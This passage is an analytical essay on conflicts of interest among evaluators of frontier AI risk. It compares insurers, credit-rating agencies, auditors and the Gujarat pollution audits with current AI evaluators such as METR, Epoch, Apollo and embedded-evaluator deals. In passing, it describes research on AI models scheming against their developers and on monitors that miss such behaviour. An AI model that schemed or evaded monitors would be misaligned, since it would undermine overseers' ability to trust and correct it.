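An insurer can also gain when a risk is overestimated. Suppose one company both evaluates and insures a developer, and the true yearly chance of a $500 million claim is 1%. The expected claim is $5 million a year, so an honest premium would be $5 million plus expenses and profit. If the company reports a 2% chance, it can justify charging another $5 million a year, which it keeps because its expected claims haven't changed.

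As with storm models, ten quiet years would not expose the error, and by then the developer would have paid $50 million too much.

The main reply to the worry about inflated estimates is that a rival could quickly expose them. An insurer that tested the same models and believed the 1% figure could offer the policy for $6 million and expect to make money before expenses. This is a good reply for common risks, but it requires a rival with the skill to run the tests and access to the developer's systems, and there may be no such rival for a $500 million AI policy.

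Reinsurers are only a partial check on risk estimates. A reinsurer that takes 80% of every claim in return for 80% of the premium will question an estimate that looks too low, because it would be underpaid. But it has little reason to question one that looks too high, because it would collect most of the overcharge.

Compulsory cover makes the problem worse, because a developer that distrusts a 2% estimate can no longer refuse to buy. It has to buy or stop work, so a sole insurer could charge almost anything short of what would drive the developer out of business. Weil would rely on insurance regulators here, noting that insurers already file their rates with the states. A regulator could limit the profit on the policy, but to check the 2% estimate it would need the technical expertise that Weil wants the government to be able to do without.

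Insurers' estimates of risk may be too low in a crowded market, whereas a single insurer's may be too high. Trout expects insurers entering a new market to charge too little at first, to win customers and collect claims data before their rivals do. Insurers also tend to loosen their requirements when cover is cheap and plentiful.

In these examples, the low policy limit is a much larger error than the inflated estimate. It leaves the insurer indifferent to 99% of a $50 million yearly harm, while the inflated estimate moves $5 million a year from a developer to an insurer. The comparison would change if the public or a regulator also relied on the 2% figure, for instance to decide whether the developer could release a model.

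### Do insurers reduce accidents?

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) make the best-known case for insurers as safety regulators in *Outsourcing Regulation*. They give two reasons why an insurer would want to reduce risk even though risk is what it sells. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer gains from every loss it prevents. Insurers can also compete for customers by reducing risk. Suppose a measure costs a factory $1 million a year and cuts its expected annual claims by $3 million. An insurer that requires the measure can lower the premium by $2 million, which leaves both sides $1 million better off, and can win the factory's business from one that doesn't require it.

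In a condensed version for the Cato Institute, they described how insurers use this position. Insurers charge careful customers less, send engineers to advise on landfills and factories, write safety codes and pay for research. They also solve problems that customers cannot solve alone. For example, a hidden tracking device in one car also deters thieves from stealing others, so drivers buy fewer of the devices than would be best overall. Insurers that cover many cars benefit from this wider deterrence, and often give a 20% discount to drivers who install one.

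Their main evidence is workers' compensation, which makes US employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault. Ben-Shahar and Logue concluded that it reduces injuries more effectively than lawsuits over fault or direct government regulation. They also cited evidence that workplaces became safer where insurers tied each employer's premium to its own record, especially among larger firms. Trout added in a 2026 article that injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, after states had made employers liable and insurers had sent in safety engineers. Factories also modernised in those years, so insurers deserve only part of the credit.

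They even proposed extending the approach to companies' financial statements, where a company otherwise hires its own auditor.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two insurance law professors, think this claims too much. Insurance makes people less careful because someone else will pay, which economists call moral hazard. Abraham and Schwarcz argue that most of what insurers do only limits this effect. Suppose a group of firms would have ten accidents a year without insurance and 14 with it. If the insurer's inspections bring the number down to 11, the insurer has prevented three accidents, but the firms still have one more than they would without insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz also doubt that competition rewards safety, because after one insurer has paid to make a client safer, a rival can offer that client a lower price without having spent anything. They do accept that specialised insurers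 can be quite effective.

Trout collected studies that support both sides. Cohen and Dehejia found strong evidence in 2004 that car insurance makes drivers less careful. A more recent US study by Jin and Vasserman found that drivers who agreed to let insurers monitor them were already safer than average and became about 30% safer still. Researchers have found that insurers covering company directors often do little to prevent misconduct, and that insurers covering discrimination claims mostly teach employers how to avoid being sued.

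Pollution is the closest comparison to AI, because its victims are usually outsiders who never chose the risk. In Trout's reading, insurance against frequent, small pollution sometimes leads to more of it, while insurance against large accidents such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks tends to reduce them. He also cites Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling companies as evidence that compulsory insurance can help where firms would otherwise go bankrupt instead of paying. These results favour his case for insuring catastrophes, but the accidents studied were small enough for an insurer to pay for and frequent enough for researchers to count.

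Nearly all of this research measures accidents, not the accuracy of insurers' estimates. An insurer can make a warehouse safer by insisting on sprinklers and still have a poor idea of how likely it is to burn. Evidence on the estimates is thinner, and Trout's best example is nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers with money at risk put the frequency of serious incidents at about one for every 400 years of a reactor's operation. A government report of the time gave one for every 20,000 years, a fiftieth of the insurers' rate. Trout says the insurers' figure turned out to be roughly right. But this is one case, and the comparison depends on what each side counted as serious.

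Having money at risk gives an evaluator a reason to look carefully at the dangers it has identified, but it helps less with finding new ones. Insurers have done badly with dangers they had not thought of. They had barely considered large terrorist attacks before September 2001, lost $32.5 billion, and then restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it. The same happened with business interruption cover in the Covid-19 pandemic. Trout found that insurers price uncertain risks fairly well once they know they are covering them, and he pointed out that governments did not foresee these events either.

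### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the most discouraging precedent for AI. In Lawfare, Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff drew on its history to argue that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that make developers safer.

The trouble began because insurers did not know how often cyberattacks happened or what they cost. For years the law did not require most organisations to report attacks other than breaches of personal data, and victims kept quiet for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity, according to a post from the Institute for Law & AI. Insurers relied on long yearly questionnaires that customers filled in themselves. Some insurers also supplied the lawyers described earlier who kept investigators' findings from the policyholder.

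The market still became profitable. Insurers can set premiums from a client's size, industry and scale of operations without knowing how careful it is. Suppose an insurer covers ten AI developers for $500 million each. Five have a 0.5% yearly chance of a full claim and five have a 1.5% chance, but the insurer cannot tell which are which. If it charges each developer $5 million, its income will equal its expected claims of $50 million, but it will have learned nothing that helps a regulator decide which developers to worry about.

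Such a premium can still discourage risk. Developers that train larger models or deploy them more widely would pay more, and Trout argues that this alone would slow the race between them. But the premium would not reward a developer for being more careful than a competitor of the same size.

Cyber insurers have improved recently. According to Trout, they now scan customers' systems continuously, partly through deals with cloud providers, and generally insist on controls such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Supporters can fairly credit this to insurers having money at risk. But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* estimates that the market took about 20 years to mature, and even then never built the verification that would let insurers control risk as well as price it. Insurers of frontier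 AI may have much less time to learn, because a model may be obsolete within a year.

Because live AI systems are cheap to test, AI insurers would at least not have to wait for customers to report their failures.

### Conditions for frontier AI

Trout (2025) tried to work out when insurers reduce harm. In his model, insurance makes the insured less careful, while the insurer's monitoring makes them more careful. The monitoring can outweigh the first effect only if something was already making the insured too careless, such as limited assets, a race for customers or overconfidence. He found the most room for improvement in large accidents that hurt people other than the customer. When the customer is the victim, the fear of losing sales already makes the insured somewhat more careful.

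Although Trout works for an AI insurance start-up, he does not claim that the market alone will make insurers careful evaluators. He compared two versions of a law requiring AI insurance. Under the worse one, many AI companies would have to carry policies of about $100 million for a wide variety of harms. Insurers would exclude catastrophes where they could, do little modelling, and wait for claims before working out what to charge. The largest developers would use captives, which are insurers owned by the business they insure.

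A captive insurer has money at risk, but it is the developer's own money. If Google's captive evaluated Google's models, it would have a strong financial interest in avoiding disaster but no independence from Google.

The version he prefers has these conditions:

- It applies only to the few developers at the frontier, and only to named catastrophic risks.
- Each policy has a limit of about $2 billion or more.
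- Insurers may not exclude the dangers they usually avoid, such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure.
- Captives do not count, and every insurer needs a high rating for financial strength.

He would also make liability clearer and stricter. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covered every developer might then prefer to keep the industry's standards low, because a safer practice at one client would make the others look negligent. Under strict liability, where the developer pays regardless of fault, the insurer could reduce its losses only by reducing the harm.

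Even with a $2 billion limit, the insurer would bear only 4% of the expected loss from a $50 billion harm. But Trout also thinks that a claim for the full limit would be large enough to force an insurer to study the danger in advance, and that a body that did nothing else would do this better than a general insurer. This is plausible, and the example of specialised nuclear insurers supports it, but nobody has tried it with AI.

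Trout expects his version to produce a single insurer, since few would volunteer. He would prefer a mutual that the developers own together. A mutual largely solves the problem of the inflated premium, because it returns any surplus to its members, and developers could lend it engineers who understand the technology. If the developers refused to form one, the government could force insurers to share the risk through a joint pool.

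It would also put the evaluated companies in charge of their evaluator. Trout answers that no single member would control the board, and each would want the others held to a high standard. That should work against one careless developer, but it would work less well against a danger shared by all the members' models, since every member would then pay more for a severe finding.

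## How much do ownership and side business bias an evaluator's findings?

If frontier developers owned the insurer that evaluated them, they could press it for mild findings. Researchers have measured how much similar stakes bias findings in other industries. Credit rating agencies rated a company somewhat more generously than their rivals did if the agency's large shareholders had invested in the company, or if the company bought other services from the agency. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, whom factories hired and paid directly, did far worse, wrongly passing more than a quarter of readings. Studies of company auditors who also sold consulting have produced conflicting results.

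None of these evaluators insured the risk they assessed, so the evidence applies to insurers only by analogy.

Much of the best evidence comes from credit ratings, because two agencies often rate the same company and researchers can compare their opinions. They measure the difference in notches, which are the steps on a scale that runs from AAA through AA+, AA and AA- down to C. Bonds rated BBB- or better count as investment grade, and many funds are not allowed to buy anything lower.

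### Shareholders of a rating agency

Moody's belonged to the business information company Dun & Bradstreet until October 2000, when it became a separate listed company. Over the next decade, Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment group, held an average of 16.4% of Moody's shares, and the fund manager Davis Selected Advisors held 6.9%. Both also owned shares in companies whose bonds Moody's rated.

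In *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015) measured the gap between the ratings that Moody's and its main rival, S&P, gave to each of 9,550 bonds issued by 972 companies between 2001 and 2010. Most things that make a bond risky should affect both agencies' ratings, so a wider gap for companies connected to Moody's owners suggests that ownership influenced Moody's ratings. They treated a bond as connected if its issuer had made up at least 0.25% of Berkshire's or Davis's portfolio for a year and that owner had held at least 5% of Moody's for three years, which was true of 927 bonds.

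Moody's was 0.467 notches more generous than S&P to the connected bonds, after the researchers allowed for differences in the companies and the bonds. This is equivalent to an extra notch on nearly half of them. S&P was no harsher than usual on these bonds, so the difference came from Moody's. The favour grew with the owners' stakes, reaching 0.73 notches for the tenth of connected companies in which they held the largest stakes. It was also larger for Berkshire's companies (0.588) than for Davis's (0.45). Moody's did not favour the companies of shareholders who held a large block of its shares for only a short time.

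Moody's was also slower to downgrade connected bonds. In 398 cases both agencies cut a bond from the same old rating to the same new one within a year, and for connected bonds Moody's acted an average of 71 days later relative to S&P.

An extra notch from Moody's lowered the interest rate on a new bond by about 0.26 percentage points, so 0.467 notches saved the issuer of an average $325 million bond about $400,000 a year. US rules require large investment managers to publish their shareholdings, so investors could have looked them up. Yet Kedia and colleagues found no sign that investors trusted Moody's less on connected bonds. This suggests that disclosure alone may not lead readers to discount a conflicted finding, although this part of the study covered only 1,618 bonds.

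Buffett and Moody's may have liked the same sound companies. To test this, the researchers looked at companies in which Berkshire and Davis already had large holdings before Moody's was listed, and found that Moody's had not favoured them then. However, *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2014) had found that Moody's became more generous to issuers in general after it was listed. This weakens the test, because some of the change at the connected companies may be part of that wider loosening. The main result does not have this problem, since it compares connected with unconnected bonds that Moody's rated during the same years.

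Moody's may also have known more than S&P about the connected companies and been right to rate them higher. The natural check is whether their bonds defaulted, but none of the connected new bonds did so within two years. The researchers instead used default probabilities calculated from share prices, and the price of insurance against default around the time of rating changes. Neither measure suggested that Moody's was better informed. These are reasonable substitutes, but it remains less certain that Moody's was too generous than that it was more generous than S&P.

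The largest limitation is that the result depends on two shareholders of one agency. The only test elsewhere is small and involves S&P, which belonged to the publisher McGraw-Hill. Goldman Sachs counted as a stable large shareholder of McGraw-Hill for three quarters of the period. In those months, companies in which Goldman had large holdings issued 179 bonds, and S&P rated these bonds relatively generously. This relative generosity disappeared for 25 bonds with ties to the owners of both agencies.

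The figures above come from a working paper. The journal version, *Large shareholders and credit ratings* (2017), reports that Moody's was more favourable than both S&P and Fitch, the third large agency. A later preprint, *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls*, estimates how ratings of Berkshire's companies would have developed had Moody's not been listed, and reports significant and persistent rating inflation. Because the preprint uses a different method, the result is less likely to be an artefact of the first, but both papers study the same agency and the same owner.

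Moody's said in a statement printed in the Financial Times that share ownership had "absolutely no bearing on our ratings actions". Rajgopal told Goizueta Business School, where he taught, that his study did not prove analysts had deliberately favoured anyone, "but there's a lot of statistical smoke". Analysts could have favoured companies Berkshire held without anyone at Berkshire asking, because the holdings were public, issuers had every reason to mention them, and Moody's paid its staff partly in bonuses and stock options.

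The US ban on rating agencies owning the securities they rate would not have prevented any of this, because it does not cover an agency's shareholders. The EU rule does, but its ban applies only when the shareholder owns at least 10% of the rated company. Kedia and colleagues instead measured how much the company mattered to the shareholder's portfolio. A 3% stake in a very large bank could be one of an investor's biggest assets and still fall well below the EU threshold.

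### Rating agencies that sell other services

In 2010 India's securities regulator began requiring rating agencies to publish what share of their income from each rated company came from services other than ratings, such as consulting, industry research and advice on risk management.

Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, used the disclosures to compare the ratings that different agencies gave the same company in the same year. Their data contain 26,760 observations from 2010 to 2015, each recording one agency's rating of one company in one year. Agencies that sold a company other services rated it about 0.3 notches higher than agencies that did not, and ratings tended to be higher the more the company paid for those services.

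The effect was larger where a better rating was worth more. When the agencies disagreed about a company and another agency had placed it just below AA- or BBB-, the paid agency was about one notch more generous. Baghai and Becker warn that choosing these companies partly by their ratings could exaggerate the figure.

Unlike the Moody's study, this one could check the ratings against defaults. The average company had a 3.8% chance of defaulting in the following year. Among companies with the same rating, those that bought other services were about one percentage point more likely to default. If the paid agency had rated these clients higher because it knew them better, they should have defaulted no more often than other companies with the same rating.

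For companies below investment grade, the estimated difference was 12 points, but that estimate is based on fewer than 50 observations of companies that bought services. Among investment-grade companies, the difference was about 0.7 points, against an average default rate of 1.3%.

The fees may still not have caused the generous ratings. A company could have bought consulting from whichever agency already rated it most highly, perhaps as a reward or because relations were good, and this would produce the same pattern of high ratings and extra defaults. Baghai and Becker found that the current rating was linked to the previous year's payments at least as strongly as to the current year's, which suggests that the payments came first. This evidence is not conclusive, because a company might stay with the same friendly agency for years.

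Baghai and Becker also could not tell whether agencies let fees influence them or whether companies used the consulting to learn how to get a good rating. The two explanations call for different rules. The Indian agencies already kept their consultants in separate subsidiaries, behind internal barriers. A stricter barrier might stop managers from pressuring analysts, but only a ban on selling the advice would stop a client from learning from it what raises its rating. The US partly does this by banning agencies from rating structures they helped to design.

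Only 473 of the 7,083 companies in the study bought other services at any point, and financial firms accounted for 40% of the purchases. When Baghai and Becker compared ratings of the same financial firm in the same year, they found that buying a service made no clear difference, but spending more did. They described the effects as fairly modest but thought the true effect might be larger, since agencies knew that the public could now see who was paying them.

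### Auditors who also sell consulting

In 2002 the US banned auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit, on the assumption that these services made auditors more lenient. The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence from ratings, although many more researchers have looked for it.

In 2001 the SEC began requiring companies to disclose what they paid their auditors for other work, which gave researchers their first broad set of figures on these fees. In 2002 Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson used the disclosures to study about 3,000 US companies. They found that companies with high non-audit fees more often showed two signs of having managed their profits. One was a profit that just met or slightly beat analysts' forecasts, such as 51 cents a share when analysts expected 50. The other was a large amount of unusual "accruals", the part of reported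 profit that depends on accounting estimates rather than on cash received. Share prices also fell a little when companies disclosed high fees.

A year later Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew repeated the study with different methods. Companies that are growing quickly or performing unusually well tend to have unusual accruals for innocent reasons, and they may also buy more consulting. When the researchers controlled better for performance, most of the link between fees and accruals disappeared. They also found no significant link between fees and meeting analysts' forecasts, and concluded that there was no systematic evidence that auditors gave up their independence.

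Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K.R. Subramanyam studied an outcome that is easier to interpret, which is whether auditors of financially distressed companies warn investors that the company may not survive. Clients dislike these warnings, so a compromised auditor should be more reluctant to give one. They found no link between consulting fees and the warnings.

William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz came closest to testing the bans. In 2004 they compared companies that had corrected their published accounts between 1995 and 2000 with similar companies that had not. Two services that Congress banned, the design of financial information systems and outsourced internal audit, had no significant link with corrections. Tax advice, which Congress still allowed with approval, was associated with fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditor learned something useful from the work.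 Only a category of miscellaneous services was associated with more corrections.

These results do not show that the bans were a mistake. Corrections reveal only the errors that someone later found, and an auditor who overlooks a problem may help keep it hidden. A study of average companies could also easily miss a danger confined to a few very large clients, such as Enron, whose auditor earned slightly more from other work than from the audit. The bans ended most of the sales that researchers would need to study, so later work provides little evidence about the banned services. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* judged that the limits on auditors seemed to be working, but did not measure their effect.

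The contrast with the Indian ratings may be due as much to research method as to auditors' behaviour. A company has only one auditor but can have several credit ratings. About a fifth of the Indian observations came from companies that more than one agency rated in the same year, so Baghai and Becker could compare agencies' ratings of the same company. Audit researchers have to compare different companies, and may not have allowed for every difference that matters.

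### Auditors whom the polluter pays

The strongest evidence on conflicts of interest comes from an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules already barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, limited each audit team to 15 plants a year, and allowed the regulator to withdraw the licence of anyone who filed false reports.

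Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for the new system. The rest continued to pick and pay their own auditors. For the chosen plants, the researchers changed four things:

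- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900), whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges measured the pollution again for a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned up to 52,500 rupees per plant, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

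Under the old system, plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors could therefore make money only by skipping some measurements.

Near the end of the second year, engineers also checked some plants in the comparison group, whose auditors did not expect it. These auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% of the engineers' readings exceeded it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit. The next table gives the share of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

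| Plants | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, but some false reporting continued, as the remaining gap between 39% and 14% shows.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more pollution at plants where it worked under the new system. This is good evidence that the terms of the work mattered, not just the auditors' honesty. When they compared each firm's readings directly with the engineers', they found a difference in the same direction, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

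The plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The size of the effect depends partly on extreme readings from a few comparison plants. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues gave reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

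The dirtiest plants risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants at least once. Truthful audits would probably have changed less where the regulator did not act on the reports.

Since every plant in the new system got all four changes, the experiment cannot show which of them worked. The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately, and they expected the changes to depend on each other. Central payment would achieve little if plants could still choose their auditor, because auditors would compete to be lenient. Checks would do little to deter auditors while a reputation for leniency still brought in clients. Random assignment would not help if the fee were too low to cover the measurements.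 There is some evidence about the accuracy bonus, since the pollution that auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began in the second year. But all the plants in the new system got the bonus at the same time, so something else that changed that year could explain part of the rise.

Separation rules change much less than the experiment did. A typical rule bars an auditor from owning the client or selling it something else, but still lets the client hire and pay the auditor. The old system in Gujarat shows how badly that arrangement can work even when the auditor has no other stake in the client. A ban on stakes alone might achieve little if checks and bonuses produced most of the experiment's gain, and it would not reproduce a gain that came mainly from taking the choice of auditor away from the plant.

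Fraud may not be as widespread or severe among other evaluators as it was in Gujarat. Some auditors there apparently took no readings at all, and they were paid barely enough to take them. A large audit firm or a well-known AI laboratory has more reputation to lose, and any bias in its reports would probably be subtler. The checks used in Gujarat may also be harder to copy for catastrophic risks, because an engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again ten days later, but nobody can measure the yearly chance of a catastrophe.

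### Evaluators who insure the risk

In the studies of ratings and pollution, the evaluator made a risk look smaller than a rival or an independent engineer did, as one would expect when the money comes from the company under assessment or its shareholders. The Texas windstorm law guards against the opposite case, a firm that gains when the estimate is high. The studies make it plausible that such a firm would lean towards a high figure, because they show findings shifting towards the evaluator's financial interest. They do not measure how much a reinsurer or a broker would inflate an estimate.

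Insurers estimate some of their own risks for others to rely on, and there is evidence that some of these estimates are biased. An insurer has to tell regulators how much it expects to pay on claims customers have already made, and later payments show how accurate the estimate was. Kathy Petroni reported in 1992 that financially weak US property insurers underestimated these costs relative to other insurers, and did so more as they came closer to attracting regulatory attention. Having their own money at risk did not keep these insurers' estimates accurate.

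In Trout's nuclear example, insurers judged the frequency of serious incidents much better than a government report did. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because an insurer has more reason to be accurate in its own pricing than in a report to its regulator. But neither finding concerns an insurer that certifies a customer's safety to the public, as an insurer that audited AI developers would.

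The Texas modelling results allow one comparison between a broker's model and those of other firms. In August 2025, Aon's own model, Impact Forecasting, put the Texas Windstorm Insurance Association's one-in-50 loss at $3.35 billion. That was about 15% below the $3.94 billion average of the three models from firms that do not broker reinsurance, although a broker usually gains from a higher figure. This is weak evidence that brokers' models are unbiased, because it covers one insurer in one year, Aon ran all four models, and the Texas law had already barred Aon from selling that insurer reinsurance.

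A better test would copy the Indian study. It would compare loss estimates for a large number of insurers, each modelled in the same year by two firms, only one of which also arranged the insurer's reinsurance. Researchers could then see whether that firm's estimates were usually higher, and by how much. But brokers and insurers keep these figures private. Baghai and Becker could do their study because a regulator had forced the agencies to publish who paid them and for what.

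Even with such data, it would be hard to tell which estimate was right. The Indian data contained 706 observations in which a company defaulted the following year, spread over several years and many industries. But one hurricane hits hundreds of insurers at once, so a decade of claims might contain only two or three real tests of the models.

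## What stakes do today's evaluators of frontier AI hold?

The auditors in Gujarat passed polluting factories that had chosen and paid them. Some of the best-known evaluators of frontier AI avoid that problem by taking no fees from developers, but they need a developer's permission to examine its unreleased models. Others earn money from the developers they test, or sell products those developers might buy. A third group combines testing with insurance, though its customers are mainly companies that build or use AI products, not frontier developers.

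### Evaluators that take no fees

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models, often before release. Taxpayers fund it, but it needs developers' consent because no law makes them cooperate. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the institute and its American counterpart have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

The UK AI Security Institute has nothing to sell, but the government it belongs to has other interests. In July 2025 the department that runs it signed an agreement with OpenAI that covered security research and possible investment in British data centres. A minister who wants the investment might prefer a mild report on the company's models. This is a reason for care, though it doesn't show that anyone has softened a finding.

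METR, an American nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, relies on donations. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from frontier developers' employees or at their direction. The UK institute also funds it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

METR accepts large amounts of free use of developers' models, for its general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A developer that disliked a report could withdraw this free use or refuse METR access to its next model. METR also competes with developers for staff. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR has to hire and pay people who might otherwise work at a frontier laboratory. A researcher who might apply to Anthropic next year has a personal interest that METR's rules on donations do not cover.

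Some donors have ties to developers too. Jaan Tallinn, who provides most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also invested in that round. METR lists the fund and Schmidt Sciences among its supporters. A ban on gifts from employees does not, on its face, cover gifts from investors.

These ties are weaker than Berkshire Hathaway's stake in Moody's, since a donor does not own METR or collect its profits. They may also push in the opposite direction, because people who give money to make AI less dangerous may be more willing to renew a grant if the evaluator finds danger.

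### The FrontierMath disclosure

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, published a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. The benchmark consisted of hundreds of difficult problems that Epoch kept mostly secret so that models could not learn the answers in training.

On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. The same day, Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revised version of its paper. In January 2025 some of the mathematicians who had written the problems complained that nobody had told them about this support. Epoch explained that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, apart from a set that Epoch held back, and had promised verbally not to train on them. Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing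 the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement, and one of its leaders said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

When Epoch tested the public version of o3 a few months later, the model solved about 10% of the problems. The gap has innocent explanations, since the public model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had used more computing power, and the set of problems had changed. But people who read the 25% figure in December had little chance to question it, because few of them knew that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the answers.

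Epoch AI now commits to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. Epoch's *Funders* lists its work for OpenAI on FrontierMath in 2024 and 2025, and in 2026 an audit of the benchmark's data and a verifier for a newer set of open problems. It also lists work for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Epoch says that when it chooses partners, it asks whether it will keep full editorial independence over what it publishes.

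The list gives dollar amounts for most large donations, but not for these contracts. It shows that OpenAI is a repeat client, but not how much Epoch depends on OpenAI. India's disclosure rule for rating agencies was more useful for judging that kind of dependence.

Donations to Epoch are also concentrated. Coefficient Giving, a foundation financed mainly by Moskovitz, has given it about $47.8 million since 2022, more than 95% of the donations for which Epoch gives a figure. Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, within a diversified portfolio, because it expects them to gain value in the situations where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge for a research group, but it means that Epoch's savings may grow when investors become more optimistic about AI, and its measurements can influence that optimism.

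### Evaluators that sell to developers

Irregular, a venture-backed security company, tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, and it has much the same stake as a company auditor.

Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, which means secretly working against their developer's intentions. It has worked with OpenAI for some time, including on stress tests of OpenAI's training methods for preventing scheming. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, examining whether training rewards models for subverting their developer and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such subversion.

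Apollo also offers a monitoring product, Watcher. A finding that developers' monitors often miss dangerous behaviour could help Apollo sell Watcher to companies that use AI agents. This stake is like that of a Texas mould inspector who also removes mould, although a finding about OpenAI's internal monitors would lead to a sale much less directly. Apollo's working relationship with OpenAI gives it an opposing incentive to judge those monitors favourably.

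Goodfire, which develops tools for examining the inner workings of models, will also work with OpenAI. Its researchers will monitor training runs and help fix problems, mainly for OpenAI's own staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked much like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The prospect of such a sale could matter far more to an evaluator's owners than any fee, but rules that cover only current shareholdings and income would miss it. Goodfire's refusal is some evidence that it values its independence.

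### The September 2026 pledges

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company and give them access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon pledged to do the same. At the end of the month several large developers signed a voluntary White House accord that encouraged them to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

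AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, called for evaluators that frontier developers do not own or govern. It said these evaluators should have no other significant business with those developers and should refuse any payment that depends on their findings.

On the same day, 18 September, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better.

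Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group and pointed out the conflict with the letter. Whether Accenture counts as independent depends on the test. Even if Anthropic paid it $200 million a year, that would be about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion in yearly revenue, so Accenture would easily pass a limit on how much an evaluator relies on one client. But it fails a ban on other significant business with Anthropic, because it also earns money when companies adopt Anthropic's products. A severe report on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, could hurt those sales.

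Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, set out the company's own standard that evaluators should not hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. This standard is less strict for Accenture than the letter's, because it rules out dependence but not other business.

Anthropic also announced that METR had begun work inside the company. Six METR staff have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. METR is in the highest tier, where Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the findings. METR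 can object publicly to the redactions.

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, METR keeps this team's work from its other researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects. This barrier mainly protects Anthropic's secrets, unlike the barriers around analysts at investment banks, and does little to reduce any pressure on METR as a whole to keep its access.

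OpenAI followed on 16 November with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually full terms:

- Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices and workspace.
- OpenAI reviews and approves the staff whom Transluce sends.
- Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information.
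- Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

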